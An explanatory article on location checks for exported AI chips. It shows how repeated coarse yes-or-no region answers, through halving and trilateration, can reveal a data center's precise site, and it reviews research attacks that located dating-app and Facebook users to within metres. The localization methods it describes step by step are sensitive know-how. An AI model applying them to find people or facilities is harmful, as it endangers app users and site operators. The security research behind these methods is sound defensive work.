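# How repeated coarse location checks leak an AI data center's precise site

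## What is a coarse location check, and why would an operator hide its site?

AI chips are specialized processors that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models. Most advanced ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has restricted their export, chiefly to limit China's supply, and smugglers have evaded the rules by selling through shell companies in countries the rules do not cover. Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled this way. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told the magazine that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department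 agency behind the export rules, has no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after its first export.

One proposed remedy is a location check, a request that a chip, or whoever runs it, show where the chip is, to a stated coarseness such as "inside Malaysia" or "within 50 miles of this point". The party that asks is the verifier, which may be a regulator, a chipmaker or an auditor. The company or state that runs the data center is the operator. The simplest check produces a region answer, a yes or no to whether the site lies inside a stated region. A single region answer does not give away the address, as advocates assure operators, but an AI data center stays in the same place for years, so a verifier can ask again and use the combined answers to narrow down the site.

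### Timing a chip's reply

A verifier has to establish which chip is replying and how far away it is. Each chip can prove its identity by signing messages with its own secret cryptographic key, a process called attestation. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since nobody could have prepared the signature in advance, a valid one shows that the holder of that key received the message and replied. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because attackers can fake the signals, which also often fail to get through a data center's walls.

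Distance comes from the clock. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two thirds of the speed of light in empty space. The round-trip time, from sending the message to receiving the reply, has to cover the journey out and the journey back, so:

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

A 1 ms round trip over fiber means the chip is within 100 km of the landmark. The true distance is nearly always well below that limit, because cables bend, routers queue messages and the chip takes time to compute its signature. Radio links are 50% faster than fiber, so a verifier who suspects a radio link must allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip.

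Turning a distance into a region answer takes only a map. Suppose a landmark is 250 km from the nearest border. A reply after 2 ms places the chip within 200 km of the landmark. That whole circle lies inside the country, so the answer is yes. A reply after 4 ms gives a circle of 400 km, which crosses the border, so one landmark isn't enough to tell whether the chip is in the country. A second landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. The feasible area is the set of all places consistent with every answer so far.

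Timing can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away, because anyone can delay a reply. AI Frontiers points out that stalling would produce a very wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which regulators could treat as a warning sign. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also warn that fast private fiber removes some of the usual delay, so a distant chip can look closer than it is to a verifier who estimates distance from typical delays. The physical limit on the chip's distance still holds, but it is looser than such an estimate. For such reasons, they would use timing as a first line of detection and send inspectors or ask for live video when something looks wrong.

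The check's precision depends mostly on where the landmarks are. Limiting a chip's possible distance from a landmark to fifty miles (about 80 km) requires a reply within 0.8 ms, including all delays, which only a fairly close landmark will get. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than five hundred landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware, and they note that a rudimentary version has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. The method cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip without power and a network connection cannot reply.

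### Who does the measuring and who keeps the record

Most proposals assume that the landmark does the timing, so its host learns the round-trip time, the chip's identity and the internet address the reply came from. The host learns all this even when the verifier wants only a yes or no, and the raw timings can reveal more than that answer does.

The chip can do the timing instead. In 2025, researchers proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", in which tamper-resistant hardware attached to a chip checks compliance with agreed rules. To check location, the chip would measure its distance from the landmarks, keep the distances inside the hardware, and report only that it is in an allowed area. But the verifier would have to trust a clock and a set of seals in the operator's building. Somebody would also have to design and manufacture them, whereas landmark timing needs little more than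 a firmware update. The landmarks would still exchange messages with the site, so their hosts would learn something.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a routine closer to ordinary export enforcement. BIS periodically asks the exporter or the end user to start a check, and the chip then exchanges messages with the nearest landmark, which records the result. The operator knows about every check and can count them, which helps anyone who wants to limit the total. But the choice of landmark reveals information about the site even before any timing is measured. An operator that picks a server in Penang over one in Johor reveals that its site is probably in the north of peninsular Malaysia.

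Besides the verifier and the landmark host, the chipmaker may learn a site's location, since it provides the keys and firmware and, in some proposals, runs the landmarks. Anyone who later obtains any of these parties' records, by court order or theft, may learn it too. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied the division of roles in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They recommend that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. They also want a single body to know and verify the intended location of every chip, even when the chip changes hands.

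That second recommendation matters a good deal for secrecy because a central registry may hold the exact address from the start. Avellar and Grunewald also list such a registry, with each chip registered at a specific location, among the defenses against spoofing. If the registry holds the address, coarse timing doesn't hide the site from the body that runs it. Coarse timing protects the site only against parties who see the answers but not the registry, and a thief who copies the registry can read the address directly.

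The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make verification compulsory in the United States. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, as quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. A timed check is one way to comply, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as the others. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, but it was not yet law as of December 4, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

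On November 30, Nvidia announced a location check that the law does not yet require. It will require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that Nvidia can verify the location and identity of their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs.

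### What advocates promise

Supporters of location checks say coarseness protects the operator. Burga told AI Frontiers that a timing check would reveal nothing about the customer's work, "not even where exactly the chip is". An undated Center for AI Safety web page, *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, gives the precision as about 50 miles. It adds that companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

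Burga's claim is right for a single check. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers some 20,000 square kilometers, about the area of Slovenia, and a country-level answer usually covers far more. The check also reveals less than an on-site inspection of the kind that Avellar and Grunewald outline, in which the company hands over an inventory with serial numbers and a facility layout or rack map before inspectors enter. An operator that has to accept some form of verification, and worries mainly about revealing its address, would choose one timed reply over an inspection.

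The claim does not extend to a series of checks. Each new landmark or boundary can rule out a different part of the feasible area, and these exclusions accumulate because the building does not move. The promise about who keeps the data does not help either, because it restricts only the first recipient, and anyone who gets the records later can learn just as much from them.

On the same page, the advocates also argue that chip operators already collect power and temperature readings for every GPU, using tools that Nvidia promotes, and that this information is more invasive than a 50-mile radius. It may well be, since power readings can reveal when a company is training a model. But an operator that accepts such monitoring to run its own machines has not agreed to let a regulator, or a regulator's contractor, build up a record of where those machines are.

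### Reasons to keep a site private

Physical attack is a real risk for data centers. During the 2026 Iran war, Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the sites as still offline in September, months after the strikes. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that some customers' data was permanently lost. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), though this is Iran's own account of its success. A 50-mile circle is too large an area to target with a missile, but an attacker who knows a large data center's position to within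 a few hundred meters can find it on a satellite image.

Spies also want the address, because knowing which building houses a company's most valuable models lets them approach the people who work there or look for the cables that run into it. Commercial reasons for secrecy are probably more common. A developer that is still buying land and power pays more once the sellers know who it is. A rival who learns the size and timing of a site can estimate how much computing the company will have and when.

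A military or intelligence agency may classify the location of its AI computing, or even the fact that it has any. Sensitive facilities are often "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks, so a landmark cannot reach their chips. According to the Center for AI Safety's page, the bill allows for such sites through on-site audits or through certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. Neither route produces timings, but an audit produces a file containing the address, which the operator must rely on the auditor to protect.

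### Sites that are already on the map

These concerns apply only if a site's location is still secret, and the largest sites' locations often aren't. A campus that draws hundreds of megawatts needs building permits and a grid connection, which leave public filings, and its construction is visible to commercial satellites for a year or more. The research group Epoch AI uses such material to maintain a public dataset of very large AI data centers. Iran presumably found Amazon's buildings without using chip timing measurements. An operator whose campus is already publicly listed under its name loses little when a location check narrows down the address.

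The public record contains much less about what is inside a data center. A permit names the developer, often a subsidiary with an uninformative name, and a satellite image shows roofs and cooling equipment. Neither gives the serial numbers of the chips or the name of the customer who rents them. A location check starts with a particular chip, whose sales records may lead to a particular buyer. Anyone who can combine the check and the sales records with the public record learns that this buyer's chips are in that building. They can then easily work out how much computing the buyer has, or which building houses a government's share of a commercial data center.

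A public map of data centers makes it easier for an observer to work out which one holds a certain batch of chips. Suppose a country has forty known data centers large enough to hold the batch. The observer needs only enough region answers to rule out thirty-nine of them. A feasible area of several thousand square kilometers is small enough if it contains only one of the forty. An operator whose site is missing from the map is safe from this shortcut, but repeated checks could still reveal the site's address.

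## How do yes-or-no answers add up to a precise position?

Before the first check, the feasible area contains every place where the site could be. Each region answer then removes part of it. After a yes, the verifier keeps only the places inside the region, and after a no, only the places outside it. With F for the feasible area and R for the region:

after a yes: new F = F ∩ R (the part of F that overlaps R)

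after a no: new F = F \ R (the part of F that lies outside R)

Computer scientists use the same construction for secrets of any kind. *Anosy* (Guria, Vazou and colleagues, 2022) defines an attacker's knowledge as the set of secrets consistent with every answer so far. In its example, a person stands somewhere on a grid, and the attacker asks whether that person is within 100 steps of a given point. A yes for the point (200, 200) leaves a diamond of 20,201 possible positions. A yes for (400, 200) alone would leave another diamond of the same size. The two diamonds share only one corner, so if both answers are yes, the person must be at (300, 200).

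The example also shows why coarse regions can reveal a precise position. Even a huge region has a sharp edge, and moving the site a few meters across that edge would change the answer. If the edges of two large regions pass close to the site on opposite sides, the two answers together can confine it to a small area.

As long as the site doesn't move, each answer either shrinks the feasible area or leaves it unchanged, and the order of the answers doesn't affect the final result. An answer shrinks the area only if the boundary of the region asked about passes through it. For example, once a verifier knows that a site is in Ohio, it learns nothing by asking whether the site is in North America.

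### The information in one answer

Information theory measures answers in bits, where one bit is the information that halves the remaining possibilities. Suppose that a share p of them lies inside the region. A yes reveals log2(1/p) bits and a no reveals log2(1/(1−p)) bits. Weighting each by its probability gives the average:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1−p) log2(1−p)

This treats every remaining place as equally likely. If some are more likely than others, p is the probability that the site is inside the region.

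| Share of possibilities inside the region | Bits from a yes | Bits from a no | Average bits, H(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A yes-or-no question reveals at most 1 bit on average, and it reaches that limit only when yes and no are equally likely. But a single unlikely answer can reveal far more. In the grid example, the second yes reveals 14.3 bits because it reduces 20,201 positions to one. A no was much more likely and would have ruled out only the corner.

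In an ordinary compliance check, one answer is much more likely than the other. If a regulator is already 99% sure that a chip is in Malaysia, a yes reveals only 0.014 bits of information. Such a check can help catch diversion, but it is nearly useless for finding the building. Someone who wants the address would instead ask about regions that split the area where the chip could be as evenly as possible.

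### Halving a country

The contiguous United States covers about 8 million km², the same area as a rectangle 4,000 km west to east and 2,000 km south to north. In this example, that rectangle is the map, and an invented data center is 2,710 km from its western edge and 830 km from its southern edge.

The verifier first asks whether the site is in the western half. The answer is no, which leaves the strip from 2,000 to 4,000 km. The verifier then asks in turn whether the site is west of the 3,000 km line (yes), the 2,500 km line (no) and the 2,750 km line (yes). These four answers confine the site to a strip 250 km wide and reduce the feasible area from 8 million km² to 500,000 km². Eight more answers narrow the strip to just under 1 km. It is still 2,000 km long, so the verifier asks about north and south, and 11 further answers cut the length to just under 1 km as well, for a total of 23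 answers.

After n perfect halvings, 8,000,000 / 2ⁿ km² remain. Ten answers leave about 7,800 km², the size of a large county or two. Twenty leave less than 8 km², and twenty-three leave just under 1 km². Seven more would reduce the area to a square less than 100 meters across, but this would hardly matter for a data center, because a large campus may fill much of a square kilometer and anyone with a satellite image of the right square kilometer can pick it out.

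No other choice of questions could guarantee the same result in 22 answers, because 22 yes-or-no answers have only about 4.2 million possible combinations and the map has 8 million squares.

Starting from a smaller country saves only a few answers. Malaysia has about 330,000 km² of land, roughly 4% of the area in the example, and locating a site there takes 19 answers instead of 23. Searching all the land on Earth would take 28.

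The verifier also doesn't have to wait for each answer before asking the next question. In the example, the east–west and north–south searches can run at the same time. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) shows that when a group of respondents answers questions about a target's position, a well-designed batch of questions put to all of them at once reduces uncertainty by as much on average as the same number asked in sequence.

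### Circles around landmarks

A verifier would usually ask whether a chip is within a certain distance of a landmark, rather than whether it is west of an arbitrary line, so the region each question tests is a circle.

Landmark A is 1,000 km from the western edge of the map and 500 km from the southern edge. The verifier initially knows only that the site is at most 4,000 km from A. It asks whether the site is within 2,000 km, and the answer is yes. The answers for 1,000 km and 1,500 km are no, and the answer for 1,750 km is yes. Each answer halves the range of possible distances, so twelve are enough to find the distance to within 1 km, because 2¹² is 4,096. The true distance is 1,742 km, and the feasible area is now a thin ring with that radius around A. Most of the ring is off the map, and the rest covers about 2,400 km².

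Landmark B is 2,000 km due east of A. Another 12 answers give a ring around B with a radius of 439 km. The two rings cross twice, once at the site and once at its mirror image on the other side of the line through A and B. The mirror image is also on land, 170 km from the southern edge. Landmark C, in the middle of the northern edge, is 1,369 km from the site and 1,963 km from the mirror image, so a third search of 12 answers rules out the mirror image and brings the total to 36 answers.

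Finding a position from its distances to three known points is called trilateration. The algebra explains why three circles are enough. A circle of radius d around a landmark at (a, b) has the equation

(x − a)² + (y − b)² = d²

Subtracting one circle's equation from another's cancels x² and y² and leaves the equation of the straight line through the points where the circles cross. In the example, A and B give the line x = 2,710, and A and C give 2x + 3y = 7,910. The two lines meet only at x = 2,710 and y = 830, which is the site. If all three landmarks were on one straight line, the two equations would describe the same line, and the site's mirror image would remain a possible position. Adding more landmarks in line with those three would not rule it out.

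The verifier can manage with 25 answers instead of 36, close to the 23 of perfect halving. After the second landmark only two small patches remain, and a single question, such as whether the site is within 1,700 km of C, is enough to choose between them. *The Marco Polo Problem* (Gila, Goodrich and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a searcher who can draw circles around any point. To find one target within a distance n, the searcher first shrinks the circle until the target's distance from the starting point is known to within one unit. The searcher then moves the circle's center along the resulting ring, repeatedly halving the part of the ring that could contain the target. The whole search takes 2⌈log2 n⌉ questions plus a small constant, where the brackets mean rounding up.

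An operator with several sites is slightly harder to locate if the verifier can ask only whether any of them is in the circle. A yes then no longer rules out the land outside the circle, and yeses for two circles may refer to different sites. Gila and colleagues' method for this case locates one of the sites in at most 2.53⌈log2 n⌉ questions. For a circle large enough to enclose the whole example map, that is at most 30 questions, compared with 24 plus the small constant for a single site. Most proposed checks would avoid this problem because each one concerns a particular chip, which can be in only one place.

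An attacker can also start with fairly rough distances. In *All Your Location are Belong to Us*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2013) designed an attack on apps that show users their approximate distance from each other. The attacker reports three false positions, then measures again from the point that best fits the three distances. Each round brings the attacker closer to the target. Once the distance falls to the smallest value the app displays, the attacker uses yes-or-no questions to halve the remaining box, alternating between the two directions.

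All these counts depend on a no being as reliable as a yes. In timed checks a no is less reliable, because a late reply does not prove that the chip is far away. A cautious verifier would therefore use only the fast replies, and for each landmark keep the smallest circle shown to contain the chip.

The verifier can still locate a site precisely using only yes answers. If the site is inside the triangle between three landmarks, a step in any direction takes it farther from at least one of them. Three full circles centered on the landmarks, with edges passing exactly through the site, therefore share only that point. The example site is inside such a triangle, and if each circle is up to 1 km too large, the three share at most about 14 km². In practice, network delays make the circles far larger, which protects the operator more than the unreliability of no answers does.

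### Circles of one fixed size

The Center for AI Safety describes a check with a radius of about 50 miles, so a verifier limited to that check cannot begin with a circle that covers half the country. Argyros, Petsios and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Privacy Guarantees of Location Proximity Services*, worked out how many extra questions an attacker needs under such a restriction. They studied apps that show people which other users are nearby.

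They model such an app as a disk oracle. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers one kind of question. The attacker submits a point on the map, and the oracle returns 1 if the target is within a fixed distance r of that point and 0 otherwise. The attacker may submit any point because a phone can report a false position to the app. The map is a grid of separate points, which reflects the limited accuracy of real positioning, and the attacker wants to find the target's grid point.

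The attack begins with a covering stage, in which the attacker asks about one disk after another until the oracle returns a yes. Fewer disks mean fewer questions, but for large maps, the smallest set of disks that covers the area is very hard to compute. Argyros and colleagues instead lay out the disks in a hexagonal pattern, which takes little computing and never needs more than five times the smallest possible number of disks.

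After the first yes, the attacker knows that the target is inside one disk of radius r, and runs an algorithm called DiskSearch:

1. Draw the smallest rectangle around the remaining points, and find the line that runs down its middle, parallel to the long sides.
2. Start with a disk of radius r just outside one end of the rectangle. Slide it inward along the line, one grid step at a time, and stop just before it covers more than half of the remaining points.
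3. Ask the oracle about that disk. After a yes, keep the points inside it, and after a no, keep the points outside. Repeat until one point is left.

The disk's size is fixed, but the attacker can slide it until it covers about half of the remaining points. The split is rarely exact because each step of the slide adds several points at once. The disk moves along the rectangle's long side, so the number of points each step adds is at most proportional to the length of the short side. Argyros and colleagues use this limit to prove that, with n points remaining, the larger part exceeds n/2 by at most a constant times √n. For large n, that excess is less than n/4, so each question removes at least a quarter of the points, and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

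A disk of radius r contains about πr² grid points, and log2(πr²) equals 2 log2 r + 1.65. DiskSearch therefore needs O(log r) questions, or at most a constant multiple of log r for large r.

The authors also prove a matching lower bound. For the search inside a disk, they use the same counting argument that ruled out 22 answers for the example map. A method that asks q questions can distinguish at most 2^q positions, so telling πr² points apart takes at least log2(πr²) questions. The covering stage has a minimum too, since an unlucky attacker may hear no until its disks have covered nearly the whole area. In the worst case, any method that makes no random choices needs a number of questions at least proportional to

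(smallest number of disks that covers the area) + log r

For the continental United States, Argyros and colleagues calculate that the covering stage takes 850 disks with a radius of about 64 km, the largest that the check-in app Swarm used. Each disk covers about 13,000 km², or 0.16% of the country, so the first question reveals 0.017 bits on average. An attacker who has no idea where to start would typically ask more than 400 questions before the first yes. That yes provides about 9 bits, because it narrows the search from 8 million km² to 13,000 km². Narrowing it further to one square kilometer takes another 14 bits, or about 14 more questions if each one splits the remaining area nearly in half.

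Outside knowledge shortens the slow stage. An attacker who already knows the state needs at most 98 disks for Texas, 64 for California and 28 for New York.

A location check on a data center would usually skip the covering stage. The operator has told the verifier roughly where the site is, or has at least picked a nearby landmark, so both sides expect the first 50-mile check to succeed. A yes narrows the site to an area of about 20,000 km², and 15 more answers that each halve the remaining area would narrow it to less than 1 km². Enlarging the permitted circle is a weak defense at this point, because doubling its radius to 100 miles quadruples the area but requires only two more answers.

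The comparison with apps overstates what the verifier can do in one respect, because a phone can claim to be anywhere, while a landmark is a physical server in a fixed place. If the rules allow only one radius around each existing landmark, the verifier cannot move its disk to the position that DiskSearch requires. It can use only the edges that already cross the feasible area, and there may be none. If it can choose its own centers, or move a border by a few kilometers at will, the logarithmic count still applies. An operator negotiating the terms of a check should therefore pay more attention to who chooses the regions than to how large they are.

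### Choosing from a list of known sites

A verifier with a public map of data centers only has to find the right building on a list, which takes fewer answers than finding the right square kilometer in a country. If N sites are equally likely and each answer rules out about half of those remaining, the verifier needs log2 N answers, rounded up. A list of 4,000 sites takes 12 answers and a list of 32 takes 5. In the previous section's example of a country with forty suitable data centers, six answers are enough to identify the right one.

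The verifier may need only one landmark. It can sort the candidates by their distance from the landmark and draw a circle at the median distance. Half of them are inside, so the answer provides a full bit of information, and the verifier can repeat the step with the half that remains. On open land, a single landmark narrows the position only to a ring, and the verifier needs trilateration to locate the site within it. With a list of candidates, it needs a second landmark only if two of them are almost exactly the same distance from the first. In the earlier example, the ring around A covered about 2,400 km². If 4,000 sites were spread evenly over the country, a ring of that size would contain only one or two of them.

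In practice, some candidate sites are more likely than others. A sales record may point to a particular company, or only a few of the sites may have enough power for the chips in question. In *Twenty (simple) questions*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) explain that if the candidates have probabilities π, the best strategy needs on average at least H(π) yes-or-no questions and fewer than H(π) + 1. Here H(π) is the entropy, which extends the formula for H(p) to more than two possibilities. Suppose that one site on a list of 32 has a 50% chance of being the right one, and the other 31 share the rest equally. The entropy is then about 3.5 bits instead of 5. The verifier asks about the most likely site first, and half the time it needs no second question.

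Limiting the search to simple regions hardly slows it down, even though the best strategy could call for oddly shaped regions that pick out scattered sites. Dagan and colleagues show this for a list in a fixed order, using only two kinds of question, "does it come before this item?" and "is it this item?". In their method, the searcher asks about the most likely item if its probability is above 30%, and otherwise asks the before-or-after question that splits the probability most evenly. This takes at most H(π) + 1 questions on average, whatever the probabilities are. If the data centers are sorted from west to east, the searcher can ask the first kind of question by checking which side of a north–south line the site is on. The second kind requires checking a region that contains just one candidate, which can be a 50-mile circle if the nearest other candidate is far enough away.

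Neighboring sites are harder to tell apart. When several campuses are within a few kilometers of each other, the verifier needs a region whose edge runs between them. The region can still be as large as a country, but the answer has to be accurate at its edge, and a timed check with several milliseconds of unexplained delay would be too imprecise.

A list of candidate sites can also be incomplete. If the true site is missing, the answers may rule out every candidate or leave a wrong one. The verifier can test the last candidate by asking whether the chip is within a kilometer or so of it. If the answer is no, the verifier has to search the remaining area without the list. The earlier answers still hold because they were about regions, and they have already made that area much smaller, so trying the list first wastes very few checks.

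### Asking the same question again

If the answers are exact and the site has not moved, repeating a question adds no information. The first answer already placed the feasible area inside or outside the region, so the same answer again rules out no new places. In the formula, p is then 1 or 0, so H(p) is zero. A regulator that asks every week for ten years whether a chip is in Malaysia receives about 520 yeses, which together reveal no more about the address than the first one did.

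Repeats of the same question still help the regulator, because they show that the chip has not left. An operator can agree to frequent checks without losing more privacy, as long as the question stays the same and the verifier receives only the answer. A rule that counted every check equally would treat these harmless repeats the same as questions that narrow down the site.

If answers contain random errors, repeating a check adds evidence because the errors tend to average out. If the chip has moved, the old answers describe its previous location, and combining them with new ones can leave no location that fits them all. Argyros and colleagues faced this problem when they tracked moving people. If a new answer did not overlap the old area at all, they kept both areas. A verifier of data centers would face the problem only rarely, when an operator sells chips or ships them to another site.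 It could then discard the old answers and start again.

The region a question covers can also change while its wording stays the same. "Inside a permitted country" covers a different area whenever the government revises its list of countries, and "Within 50 miles of the nearest landmark" changes when a new landmark opens nearby. Repeating the question after even a small change can reveal more about the site's location. If a site has passed one 50-mile check and the center of the circle then moves by 10 km, about 8% of the old circle is outside the new one, so the second answer gives 0.4 bits of information on average. A no reduces the feasible area from 20,000 km² to a crescent of about 1,600 km².

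## Has this worked against real services?

Researchers have located people, often to within 20 m, by combining coarse answers from Facebook and at least nine other apps. These services tell users roughly how far away other people are, or list who is nearby, but keep the exact positions on their own servers. Anyone with an account can ask again from a different place, much as a verifier can repeat a location check from a different landmark.

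Argyros and colleagues cite 2014 news reports that the Egyptian government also used trilateration to find and imprison users of gay dating apps. Grindr, one of those apps, responded by hiding distances by default in countries where its users faced persecution.

### Facebook, Swarm and Grindr

Argyros and colleagues, who proved the theorems in the previous section, also attacked live services. They created their own target accounts, gave each one a known position, and measured the distance between that position and the attack's estimate. The results therefore exclude the error in a real phone's satellite positioning, which is typically up to 10 m. The researchers ran each attack on Facebook and Swarm 100 times, with the target at random places in New York.

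| Service | Average number of questions | Distance from the true position |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 20.5 | Always under 5 m |
| Swarm, accurate attack | 55.9 | Under 9 m in half the runs, under 20 m in 98% |
| Swarm, fast attack | 18.2 | Under 10 m in 40% of runs, under 30 m in 95% |
| Grindr, distances hidden | 58 | Within 10 m for 67% of targets, within 19 m for 98% |

Facebook had a feature that showed which friends were nearby, with distances rounded to half a mile (about 800 m) or more. The attacker, who had to be the target's friend, first used these rounded distances for a rough trilateration. After that, the attacker only checked whether Facebook showed the smallest distance or a larger one, which revealed whether the target was inside a circle with a radius of half a mile. The attack took about three seconds, and every run narrowed the target's location to an area smaller than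 100 m². Starting from a square half a mile wide, that would take 13 perfect halvings and leave seven or eight of the 20.5 questions for the first stage, so the live attack came close to the theoretical minimum.

Facebook tried to stop users from changing location implausibly fast. But a request for nearby friends included its own coordinates, and Facebook did not compare them with the user's last known position. The attacker could therefore send requests from any point on the map without appearing to move.

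Foursquare's app Swarm should have been harder to attack because it divided the map into a grid of fixed cells, each 252 by 274 m, and assigned each user to the nearest grid point. An attacker who learned only the grid point could not have located the target more precisely than one cell, or about 69,000 m².

However, the server's reply also included a distance, which Swarm calculated from the user's true position and then rounded in steps of 30 m, with a little randomness. Each reply therefore placed the target in a fairly thin ring around the point the attacker had chosen, and rings from several points overlapped in an area far smaller than the cell. In half the runs, that area was at most 1,160 m². The dating app MeetMe made a related mistake at the time, moving the attacker to a grid point but measuring the distance from there to the target's true position. A grid protects someone only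 if the service discards the true position before it calculates anything else, as Facebook and Foursquare began to do after the researchers contacted them.

The attack on Grindr worked even when the app showed no distance at all, because it still listed nearby users in order of distance. The attacker used two accounts and proceeded as follows:

1. Place the first account at a chosen point, and the second at a chosen distance r from it.
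2. Request the list of users near the first account.
3. If the target comes before the second account in the list, the target is within r of the chosen point. Otherwise, the target is farther away.

This let the attacker check whether the target was inside a circle of any size, centered anywhere. The search area started with a radius of 600 m, and cutting it exactly in half 14 times would have reduced it to less than 100 m². The actual average of 58 questions includes extra requests, because each reply listed only 50 users and the target was sometimes farther down the list. The researchers also located users of a fourth service, Skout, which added random noise to its distances.

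### Fifteen dating apps in 2023

These attacks still worked on some services after they were publicized. In *Swipe Left for Identity Theft* (2024), Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues tested whether one user could work out another's position on 15 dating apps, each with at least 10 million downloads. They used their own accounts and the January 2023 versions of the apps. Six apps revealed a near-exact position, seven did not, and the researchers could not test the other two.

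| Apps | How the app handled positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Badoo, Bumble, Hinge, Hily | Filtered profiles by exact distance | Near-exact position |
| happn | Rounded distances calculated from exact positions | Near-exact position |
| Grindr | Rounded coordinates to three decimal places, then calculated distances | Position within a square of about 111 m |
| Tinder, LOVOO | Moved each user to a point in a grid cell 1 mile or 1 km wide | No accurate position |
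| MeetMe, Tagged, OkCupid, POF, Meetic | Used only the user's town | No accurate position |
| Tantan, Jaumo | Signed messages, which the researchers could not imitate | Not tested |

The first group is the closest to a region answer. Users of these apps can set a filter to show only profiles within a chosen distance. Hinge and Hily did not display distances, but their filters compared the chosen limit with the exact distance, so whether a profile appeared was a yes-or-no test of whether it was within that limit.

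The attack on these filters was simpler than DiskSearch. The attacker started in the target's city, which many of the apps displayed, and moved in one direction in small steps until the profile disappeared. The target was then almost exactly the filter's distance away. Repeating this in two other directions gave the three distances needed for trilateration. The small steps also avoided sudden jumps that a service might notice. The researcher Karel Dhondt told the news site TechCrunch that the attack was precise to about 2 m, as quoted in Slashdot's *Bumble and Hinge Allowed Stalkers To Pinpoint Users' Locations*.

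The attack on happn used a similar trick with rounded distances. The app's data gave each distance rounded up to the next value in a list that began with 249, 499, 999 and 1,999 m. Rounding hid the exact distance from an attacker who stayed in one place, but one who moved to the exact point where 499 changed to 999 knew that the target was 499 m away.

Some companies had fixed one leak but not another. According to Heaton's *Vulnerability in Bumble dating app reveals any user's exact location*, Tinder once sent distances to 15 decimal places, then switched to rounded ones. Bumble also rounded distances, but Heaton still located its users in 2021. In 2023, Bumble's filter still revealed users' positions. Grindr continued to hide distances in countries such as Egypt, but Dhondt and colleagues found they could recover them with a single account by changing the minimum distance in requests for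 nearby users.

Only one of the 15 privacy policies, Grindr's, warned users that someone might infer their location from the app's answers.

### What the companies changed

The makers of 12 of the 15 apps acknowledged the researchers' report, and the makers of nine deployed fixes. In slides for the 2024 Black Hat security conference, Dhondt and colleagues said the companies had fixed all the location leaks. Bumble made its fix in early 2023, and Hily worked with the researchers to develop a new way of encoding positions, according to SC Magazine's *Location pointing vulnerability prevalent in dating apps*.

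The usual fix was to round coordinates to three decimal places before using them, which locates a user only to within a square up to 111 m wide. Grindr already did this and chose to keep that precision. Its chief privacy officer said that the app is many users' only connection to the LGBTQ+ community and that showing who is close by is essential to it, as Jennings-Trace reported in *Privacy flaw in top dating apps could have revealed user location*.

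In their paper, the researchers call this amount of rounding insufficient, especially in sparsely populated areas, where the square may contain a single house. In a city, it may be enough to hide which apartment someone lives in. It would not hide a data center, because a large campus is several times wider than the square.

### Tests since then

The order in which an app listed users could still reveal where they were. Hoang, Asano and Yoshikawa (2016), in *Your Neighbors Are My Spies*, used this order to locate their own test phone at Kyoto University through Grindr, and found that the method also worked on Hornet, another dating app. They also tested Jack'd, which let users choose whether others saw their distance to the precision of a street, a neighborhood or a city. The setting did not change the distance the app displayed, so it did not protect users who relied on it to hide their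 precise distance.

Eight years later, the order of Hornet's user list still revealed where users were. In tests for the security company Check Point, Bukhteyev (2024), in *The Illusion of Privacy*, placed a second account at half the possible distance to the target, checked which of the two came first, and repeated the halving ten times. Hornet scrambled the order of users whose distances differed by less than about 50 m, so a single measurement could be off by almost that much. Bukhteyev reduced this error by measuring from many places and averaging the results. When he started from an area a few hundred meters across, 50 sets of reference points always brought the error below 10 m. Hornet's developers changed the app shortly before publication, after which the precision was about 50 m however many reference points he used.

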